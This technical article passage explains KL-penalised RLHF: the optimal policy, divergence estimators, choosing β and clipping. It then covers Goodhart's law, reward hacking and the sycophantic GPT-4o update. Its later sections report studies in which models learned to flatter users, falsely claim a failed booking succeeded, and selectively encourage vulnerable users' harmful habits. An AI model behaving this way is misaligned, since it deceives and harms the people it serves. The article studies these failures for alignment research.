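At β = 1, the weights before rescaling are 0.70 for A, 0.29 × 2.72 = 0.79 for B and 0.01 × 148 = 1.48 for C. They sum to 2.97, so C gets about half of the probability. Halving β squares each multiplier, which raises C's from 148 to about 22,000 and leaves almost no probability for A and B.

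At the optimum, all responses also have the same penalised reward, so making any one of them more probable would not increase the expected penalised reward. At β = 1, C has a score of 5 and a log-ratio of 3.91, so its penalised reward is 1.09. A has a score of 0, but it is less probable than under the reference model, so its log-ratio is −1.09 and its penalised reward is also 1.09. B has the same penalised reward.

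In practice, training may stop well short of the optimum. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained versions of GPT-2 with a KL penalty. In one experiment, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so they could estimate the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training continuations, the policy's reward was still significantly below the optimum for its divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate would have required too many samples. Very roughly, a policy 10 nats from the reference model concentrates on responses that the reference model writes once in 22,000 attempts.

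### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Without the penalty, the optimal policy for the three responses would always answer C. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse and point out that a perfect reward would not prevent it. A model that maximises reward alone gives its single best response every time, so it loses the original model's variety and any information about uncertainty that the original probabilities carried.

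With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence given that possibility) and then rescales. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues make this exact by defining an event, that a response is "optimal", with probability $e^{r}$ (with β = 1 and rewards of zero or less). Subtracting 5 from every score in the example meets the condition on rewards and leaves the optimum unchanged. The event then has probability 0.007 for A, 0.018 for B and 1 for C. Conditioning the reference model on this event gives the β = 1 row of the table.

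One can also use these probabilities to sample from the optimum without training anything, by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each A with probability 0.007, each B with probability 0.018, and every C. About one draw in 50 survives, and half of the survivors are C. For Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates the choice of a target distribution from the choice of how to reach it, whether by reinforcement learning, filtering or some other method. In the example, the problem with C comes entirely from the target, so a better optimiser would only reproduce it more accurately.

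The Bayesian reading is especially simple for verifiable rewards, where correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. With β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Unless correct answers are extremely rare, the optimal policy is practically the reference model conditioned on being correct. If the reference model succeeds 1% of the time, the KL divergence of this policy from it is log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, and the penalty is only 0.23. A small β therefore barely limits accuracy, but at the optimum it preserves the relative probabilities of different correct solutions.

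Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They observe that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, while methods that minimise a divergence without maximising a reward can work well. But the reinforcement learning and Bayesian descriptions of the penalised objective have the same gradients, so the choice between them affects how people explain the method more than what it does. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing β and does not explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, a pattern Anthropic researchers reported in 2022.

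The word "evidence" can also mislead, since at β = 1 the mistaken score of 5 counts as evidence of 148 to 1 for C over A. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which applies the Bayesian reading to AI safety, describes training under a strong penalty as a modest update. It also cites a finding that explicit penalties increased the proxy reward reached at a given divergence but not the true reward.

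### Charging the penalty token by token

The log-likelihood of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its penalty is too:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \Big[\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The training program keeps a frozen copy of the reference model to compute each token's log-ratio, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. A token with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference model has a log-ratio of 0.69 nats, while one with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 has a log-ratio of −0.69. The log-ratio can therefore be negative for a single token or a whole response, although its true average over the policy's responses cannot be negative.

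The KL penalty is commonly applied in either the reward or the loss. The PPO recipe behind InstructGPT subtracts it from the reward at each token. The algorithm then treats the penalty like any other reward, so an early token's return includes penalties for drift that it causes later. GRPO instead adds a KL estimate to the loss and differentiates it with the other terms.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that the first method may discourage long answers, because reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over a response and PPO therefore penalises the total drift. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, the drift totals 1 nat over a 100-token answer and 100 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. With β = 0.05, the penalties are 0.05 and 5 points, so the long chain would lose far more than the one point it could gain for a correct answer. GRPO's standard loss averages over the tokens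 of a response, which removes this penalty on length.

### Three estimators of the divergence

Training programs estimate the divergence from samples, usually with one of three formulas that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out in a blog post. Write $\delta = \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the log-ratio of a sampled token or response. Then

$$k_1 = \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\delta} - 1 + \delta$$

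The reverse KL divergence is defined as the average of $k_1$ over samples from the policy, so $k_1$ is unbiased. It is also noisy, because its positive and negative values have to cancel. $k_2$ is never negative and varies much less when the two models are close, but its average only approximates the divergence. $k_3$ adds $e^{-\delta} - 1$ to $k_1$. The added term averages to zero over samples from the policy, which keeps $k_3$ unbiased, and tends to offset the fluctuations in $\delta$. Like $k_2$, $k_3$ is never negative.

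Two cases illustrate the differences. In the first, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The true divergence is 0.0050 nats, but a single sample of $k_1$ is either +0.095 or −0.105. The second case is the three-response policy at β = 1, where the divergence is 1.67 nats.

| Estimator | Small drift: average (standard deviation) | Large drift: average (standard deviation) |
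|---|---|---|
| True KL | 0.0050 | 1.67 |
| $k_1$ | 0.0050 (0.100) | 1.67 (2.26) |
| $k_2$ | 0.0050 (0.0005) | 3.96 (3.69) |
| $k_3$ | 0.0050 (0.0007) | 1.67 (1.29) |

$k_2$ and $k_3$ are both excellent estimators when the policy is close to the reference model. When the policy is far from it, $k_2$ overstates the divergence by more than a factor of two in this example, while $k_3$ is correct on average and less noisy than $k_1$.

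*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that averages of $k_1$ can be negative, even though a KL divergence cannot, and proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator. This kind of estimator replaces part of a random quantity with its exact average. For a language model, this means summing over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the token the policy sampled.

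### Which estimators give the right gradient

An estimator can have the right average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this problem in several open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. When the policy's weights change, the average of an estimator $k$ changes for two reasons, because the value of $k$ changes for each response and because the policy starts to produce different responses:

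$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\nabla k\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[k\, \nabla \log \pi\big]$$

A program that differentiates $k$ in the loss treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it computes only the first term. Subtracting $k$ from the reward instead gives only the second term.

For $k_1$, the first term is zero on average. In the small-drift case, raising the log-odds of the first response by a tiny amount raises its log-probability by 0.45 times that amount and lowers the other response's by 0.55 times that amount. The policy samples the first response with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45, so the weighted changes are 0.55 × 0.45 and −0.45 × 0.55, which cancel. Putting $k_1$ in the loss therefore adds noise without restraining the policy. It does restrain the policy when it is put in the reward, because the second term is then the entire gradient.

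Although $k_2$ does not give the correct value of the KL divergence, differentiating it gives the correct gradient, $\delta\, \nabla \log \pi$, which is the same as the second term for $k_1$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses it to build a hybrid estimator that takes its value from $k_3$ and its gradient from $k_2$.

Differentiating $k_3$ in the loss, as GRPO does, produces the gradient of a different penalty, the forward KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. The two gradients are nearly equal when the policy has drifted only slightly from the reference. In the first case above, the correct gradient with respect to the log-odds is 0.0497 and the gradient from $k_3$ is 0.0500. If the policy moves to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the correct gradient is 0.045 and the gradient from $k_3$ is 0.49.

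The two penalties also have different optima. Tang and Munos give the optimum under the forward penalty as $\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\lambda - r)$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For responses A, B and C at β = 2, this gives the overrated response C a probability of 58%, compared with 9% under the intended reverse penalty. The forward penalty penalises the policy for neglecting A and B, which the reference model often writes, but very little for favouring C. At β = 0.5, A has a probability of 7% under the forward penalty and only 0.3% under the reverse penalty. Switching penalties without changing β may therefore give quite different protection.

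Experiments with language models support both parts of this analysis. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, the correct gradient and the $k_3$ gradient gave about the same reward at each level of divergence, because the policy stayed close to the reference model. They then distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the smaller one, which started far from its teacher. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse divergence, while the $k_3$ gradient reduced it only slightly. Accounting for each token's effect on later tokens reduced the divergence even faster.

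Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using fresh samples from the current policy and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable, with the best scores |
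| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable, with lower scores |

A plausible explanation for the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward is that, for a single-token response, the gradient lowers the reverse divergence but raises the forward one. This pushes the policy to stop producing responses that are likely under the reference model. The forward divergence has no upper limit, and nothing in the penalty stops this push.

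At β = 0.05, using $k_1$ in the reward beat using $k_3$ in the loss on Qwen by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, relative to the lower score. On Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Shah and colleagues recommend unbiased gradients as the default. The evidence supports this for the two estimators they tested, but the same β does not restrict a policy equally under the two penalties, so part of the gap may reflect how strongly each penalty restricts the policy rather than gradient bias.

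### How DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects the estimator

These results assume that the samples come from the current policy. In practice, training usually takes several gradient steps on each large batch of responses, so most steps use samples from a slightly older policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that $k_3$ then estimates neither direction of the KL divergence, though it is still a non-negative measure of difference.

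*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that multiplies $k_3$ at each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled:

$$\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} - 1\right)$$

The ratio reweights old samples to represent the current policy, and it also corrects the gradient. The estimate becomes an average over a fixed distribution, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so the current policy affects only the terms being averaged. Differentiating the estimate therefore captures both reasons the divergence changes. This holds even for fresh samples, because the ratio's gradient is not zero even though the ratio equals 1.

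DeepSeek's main concern was tokens that have become much less probable than they were under the reference model. If the reference probability is 0.1 and the policy's is 0.0001, the uncorrected gradient pushes the token's log-probability up with a weight of 1,000, and this weight can grow without limit. With the correction, the weight is log 1,000, or 6.9, times the importance-sampling ratio. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to the large weights, and reports that the correction helped training converge stably.

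The correction is exact for the divergence at a given token, but the text before that token still comes from the older policy. Correcting for the whole response would require multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and Shah and colleagues note that this product becomes very noisy for long responses.

DeepSeek also found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths. For some, including mathematics, a weak penalty or none gave better performance. One likely reason is that a rule can check a mathematical answer, while general tasks relied on a generative reward model with rubrics, whose scores contain more errors for a policy to exploit. The final reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-V3.2 mixed reasoning, agent and general tasks, so any single β would have been a compromise.

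### Choosing β

Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty for three reasons. It kept the policy's responses varied, and it kept them in the range where the reward model was valid. It was also part of the task, because human raters judged only whether a continuation was positive or descriptive, and the penalty was meant to keep it coherent and on topic. In an experiment without the penalty, the policy filled its continuations with repeated adverbs and exclamation marks.

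A coding error showed how narrow this protection is. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but it also reversed the sign of the KL term, so the policy stayed close to natural language. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it whatever the prompt. The KL penalty kept the text fluent but did not prevent the reversed reward from making it explicit.

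The team found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments it therefore fixed a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

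If the target is 6 nats and the policy's KL divergence reaches 9, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips this to 0.2 and raises the penalty coefficient β by 2%. If the divergence stays this high, β doubles after 35 updates. When the divergence falls below the target, β shrinks. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, but fixed β at 0.1 and 0.03 for their two summarisation tasks.

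An advantage of a KL target is that it does not depend on the scale of the reward. If every score doubled, a controller would double β, which would restore the original policy. Practitioners still have to choose the target, usually from experience. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control with initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded runs that ended above 20 nats because its authors associated larger values with repetitive reward hacking.

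Later practice moved to a small fixed β. Lambert notes that TRL, a widely used training library, dropped its adaptive controller in a rewrite, and that the Allen Institute's open-instruct code uses a constant 0.05 in the loss. Developers may log the KL divergence even in runs with β = 0, because, according to Lambert, a very large divergence usually indicates a bug or a broken model. Values of β from different papers are hard to compare because the strength of a given β depends on the scale of the reward, the estimator and where the penalty is applied.

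### Limits on a single update

PPO's clipping also restricts how far the policy can move, but it measures movement from the policy that produced the current batch. For each token, PPO and GRPO compute the ratio $\rho_t$ of its current probability to its probability when sampled. With an advantage $A_t$ and a clipping range $\varepsilon$, a version of the objective with both restraints is

$$\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\Big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

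Clipping controls how quickly the policy changes during training but does not limit how far it changes in total. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token has a positive advantage and a probability of 0.10, the clipped term stops rewarding increases once the probability passes 0.12. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the limit rises from 0.12 to 0.144. Ten such rounds could raise the token's probability from 0.10 to 0.62 without exceeding the limit in any of them.

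The reference penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards the same fixed model, however many updates have passed, but it does not stop one bad batch from causing a large jump. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, because every probability ratio is still exactly 1. If a training run takes only one step per batch, the reference penalty may therefore be the only explicit restraint on the policy.

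The original 2017 PPO paper also described a version that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping and doubles or halves the penalty's coefficient to keep the divergence near a target. This adjustment resembles Ziegler and colleagues' controller, but the penalty is based on divergence from the policy before the update, so it limits the size of each step and not the total drift.

DeepSeek-V3.2 adds a further limit of this kind. It drops a response from the reward term if the response has a negative advantage and its tokens have, on average, become much less probable since sampling. The sampling probabilities are those recorded by the software that generated the response, which can differ slightly from those computed by the training software even when the weights are identical. The test therefore detects numerical mismatches as well as changes in the policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this masking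 stabilised some otherwise unstable runs, even though its objective already included both clipping and a reference penalty.

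## Why a higher reward score can go with worse behaviour

A KL penalty is worth using only if pursuing high scores far from the reference model does harm. The general reason to expect harm is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity usually breaks down when policymakers put pressure on it to control something. A reward model relies on such a regularity, the relationship between features of responses and people's choices, and training puts pressure on it.

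Goodhart's law describes the collapse of the relationship between a proxy and its goal but does not explain it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate in the same training run, but some can do more damage than others.

### Selection on noise

Suppose a reward model's score $r$ is the true quality $q$ of a response plus an error $e$ that is independent of quality. A response may score highly because it is good or because the error favours it, so picking high scorers also picks favourable errors. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its size when quality and error both follow normal distributions:

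$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \bar q + (r - \bar r)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where the bars denote averages. If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, and a response that scores 4 above average has an expected true gain of 2. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the expected gain is 1.

Best-of-n sampling with a reward model fitted to inconsistent labels selects partly for the reward model's errors. Suppose each response's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 responses will score about 2.5 above the mean, but its quality will be only about 1.25 above the mean. Selecting with a perfect reward model would give a response with quality about 1.77 above the mean.

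The fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher score still means higher expected quality. A weaker guarantee holds for any two distributions, as long as the error is independent of quality. A better response is then at least as likely as a worse one to clear any given score threshold, so the responses that clear it are at least as good, on average, as a random draw. Such noise makes the score overstate the improvement, but it cannot by itself make the selected responses worse on average than the reference model's.

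An error distribution with heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare, can still undo earlier gains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tails determine whether further optimisation is useless or harmful. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall while the proxy kept rising, and concluded that either the errors were less well behaved than assumed in the formula or another mechanism was involved.

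### Optimisation beyond the training data

A pattern that holds in the preference data may not hold for responses unlike those in the data. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data.

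A higher reward score can go with worse behaviour even when the training data contain no noise. Let $w$ be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let true quality be $8w - w^2$, which peaks at 400 words. If the training answers run from 50 to 150 words, the straight line $6w + 1$ fits their quality to within a quarter of a point. But the line gives 25 at 400 words, where true quality is 16, and 49 at 800 words, where true quality is 0. Training on the line's scores would push the policy past the best length, and the score would keep rising as true quality fell.

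Here the reward model is too simple, and more precise data from the same range might have revealed the curve. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe regime changes, in which the learned relationship is correct for the observed range but a different one applies outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately in ordinary weather but too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits, and more data from ordinary weather would not reveal the error.

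Gao and colleagues expect the extremal form to be the main cause of the falls they measured, though they did not isolate it experimentally. They add that optimised policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

### Mistaking correlation for cause

A feature can correlate with quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may give credit for length, even though making an answer longer does not necessarily make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this causal form to look much like selection on noise in their experiments, with the score rising without a matching rise in quality. The damage is greater when the feature displaces something useful.

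Agreement with the user is a feature of that kind. Users are often right, so good answers often agree with them, and some raters also simply like agreement. But when a user is wrong, agreeing replaces the correction that the user needed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when optimisation makes such agreement more common. Let $p$ be the reference model's probability of endorsing a false belief stated in the prompt. In the notation used for the KL penalty, the optimal policy changes this probability by

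$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{agrees}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{does not agree}\big]\Big)$$

where both averages are over the reference model's responses. When β is large, the sign depends on which group has the higher average reward. When β is small, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, and a few overrated responses can decide the outcome.

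Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistaken claim 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0, and the other 10%, which are warm and fluent, score 4. Corrections therefore have a higher average reward than agreeing answers, 1 against 0.4. With β = 4, the optimal policy agrees 19% of the time, slightly less often than the reference model. With β = 1 it agrees 37% of the time, and with β = 0.5, 91%. A developer who tested only the mildly optimised policy (β = 4) would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

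Optimisation amplifies a bias that Shapira and colleagues trace to the preference labels. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. When the reference model almost never endorses the false belief, the factor $p(1-p)$ is small, so moderate optimisation increases that endorsement only slightly.

### Active exploitation

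In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, someone with different goals manipulates the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the perhaps apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In post-training, the policy plays the breeders' role, but it doesn't need to intend to cheat. Sampling many responses and reinforcing those with high scores is enough to find a flaw in the score and make the policy exploit it more. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not extrapolate to stronger ones.

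In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling.

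In another setting, users described a harmful habit they wanted to continue. Most rated honest advice highly, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while advising everyone else appropriately. Average behaviour therefore looked fine, and scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were often no worse than before training. Adding safety data to the training improved scores on such tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour.

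The researchers used language models as the users and gave the vulnerable ones background text implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real users seldom give such clear cues. But the experiment shows that a policy can learn to exploit a flaw selectively, so that a small average error in the feedback causes severe harm to a few people. A policy can exploit automatic checks in a similar way when a program can pass the tests without solving the problem.

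### How much an unhackable proxy would have to match

One might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but that no amount of optimisation could turn against it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea exact. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies with

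$$\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

so that a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the score and lower the quality. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot cleans each room completely or not at all, because a choice with a higher score then always leaves at least as many rooms clean.

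This safety disappears when robots can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward. The worse robot gets the higher proxy score, so the proxy is now hackable. Language models also act at random, because they sample their responses.

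Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When a set of policies includes some policy and all sufficiently small changes to it, a proxy is unhackable on that set only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all of them. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other.

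Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can give a higher score to a worse policy. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that writes C 40% of the time and A otherwise has an average proxy reward of 0.8 and an average true reward of 1.2. A policy that always writes B scores 1 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

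The policies within one nat of a reference model also form a set of this kind, so a KL limit cannot make an imperfect proxy unhackable, though it can reduce the possible loss. The theorem does not cover finite sets of policies. Any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has some useful unhackable proxy, but a developer choosing among ten checkpoints cannot be sure of having found it.

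The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It depends only on whether a bad step exists, not on whether training would take it or how much quality would be lost. In the example with A, B and C, fully optimising the proxy leads to C, which is also the best response by the true reward. The definition also counts harmless disagreements, in which some behaviour with a low proxy reward would be very valuable. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy might give a low reward for solving climate change, but the robot is unlikely to find a solution while learning to wash dishes. The proof assumes finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

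*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers fear. A proxy that correlates with true reward on the reference policy's behaviour is hacked when optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy had. Under this definition, the proxy for A, B and C is safe to optimise fully, but a proxy can still fail if it overrates a response that is rare under the reference model.

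### How much information a safe objective would need

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a proxy safe for an extremely capable agent. They study objectives that reward outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. This freedom is also dangerous, since the agent can choose from a vast range of strategies, including many the designer never considered.

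Their argument compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by a randomly initialised network knows nothing, falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to suit it, and almost any such rearrangement would be terrible for people. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two levels. To stay above it, the proxy $\hat r$ must carry at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

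$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\epsilon)\big)$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a distribution over two results, one of which has probability $p$. The number $\epsilon$ is the average true reward from optimising the best objective chosen without any knowledge, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent aiming for it would achieve it, averaged over possible environments, and $p_{\mathrm{att}}$ is the highest of these probabilities.

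The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be achievable. The proxy has to identify many safe outcomes so that at least one turns out to be achievable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the proxy has to identify about a million of them.

With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the divergence is 2.3 bits. The bound is then 2.3 million bits if $p_{\mathrm{att}}$ is one in a million and 2.3 billion if it is one in a billion. InstructGPT's reward data contained at most 33,000 rankings of nine responses each, which carry at most about 610,000 bits. But a reward model also starts from a network pretrained on trillions of tokens of text, which contain a great deal of information about what people value. That information also counts towards the bound, so these figures do not show that a safe proxy is unattainable.

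Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures for a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. They suppose that describing one outcome takes terabytes and that the proxy must cover millions or billions of outcomes. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion for the divergence in the formula to reach a terabyte. Nobody could estimate an $\epsilon$ that small, so the example is better read as an illustration than as a calculation.

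The basic theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second version groups similar outcomes into clusters and assumes perfect generalisation within each cluster and none between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, assuming that the outcomes in a cluster are either all achievable or all unachievable. That assumption is doubtful for a broad cluster such as "the grid keeps running", where an agent needs to find only one achievable version. If reward models generalise within clusters that broad, the bound becomes small.

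Two more of the theorem's assumptions differ from present-day post-training. First, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, but developers can collect new preferences as the policy changes. Second, it assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, but developers stop training early and then deploy a model with frozen weights. Marklund and colleagues leave open when frozen models are safe and whether updating the objective would prevent catastrophe.

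They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to the best policies available without any knowledge, even a small amount of information about people's preferences lets some proxy improve on those policies. This supports limiting optimisation, but it establishes only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, not how a developer can choose them.

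### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of a proxy reward in production involves GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the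 shift. In some cases, the memory feature made the sycophancy worse.

Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In a small A/B trial, which compares versions of a model on real users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

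OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well in such a trial.

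The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, reproduced in a post on its community forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that this had led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

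OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It described its diagnosis as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. Its account therefore supports a link between the reward mixture and the sycophancy, but does not show how much the new feedback signal contributed on its own.

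### Creature words in ChatGPT

OpenAI traced a second, much less serious case further. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and similar creatures so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The pattern grew stronger with GPT-5.4.

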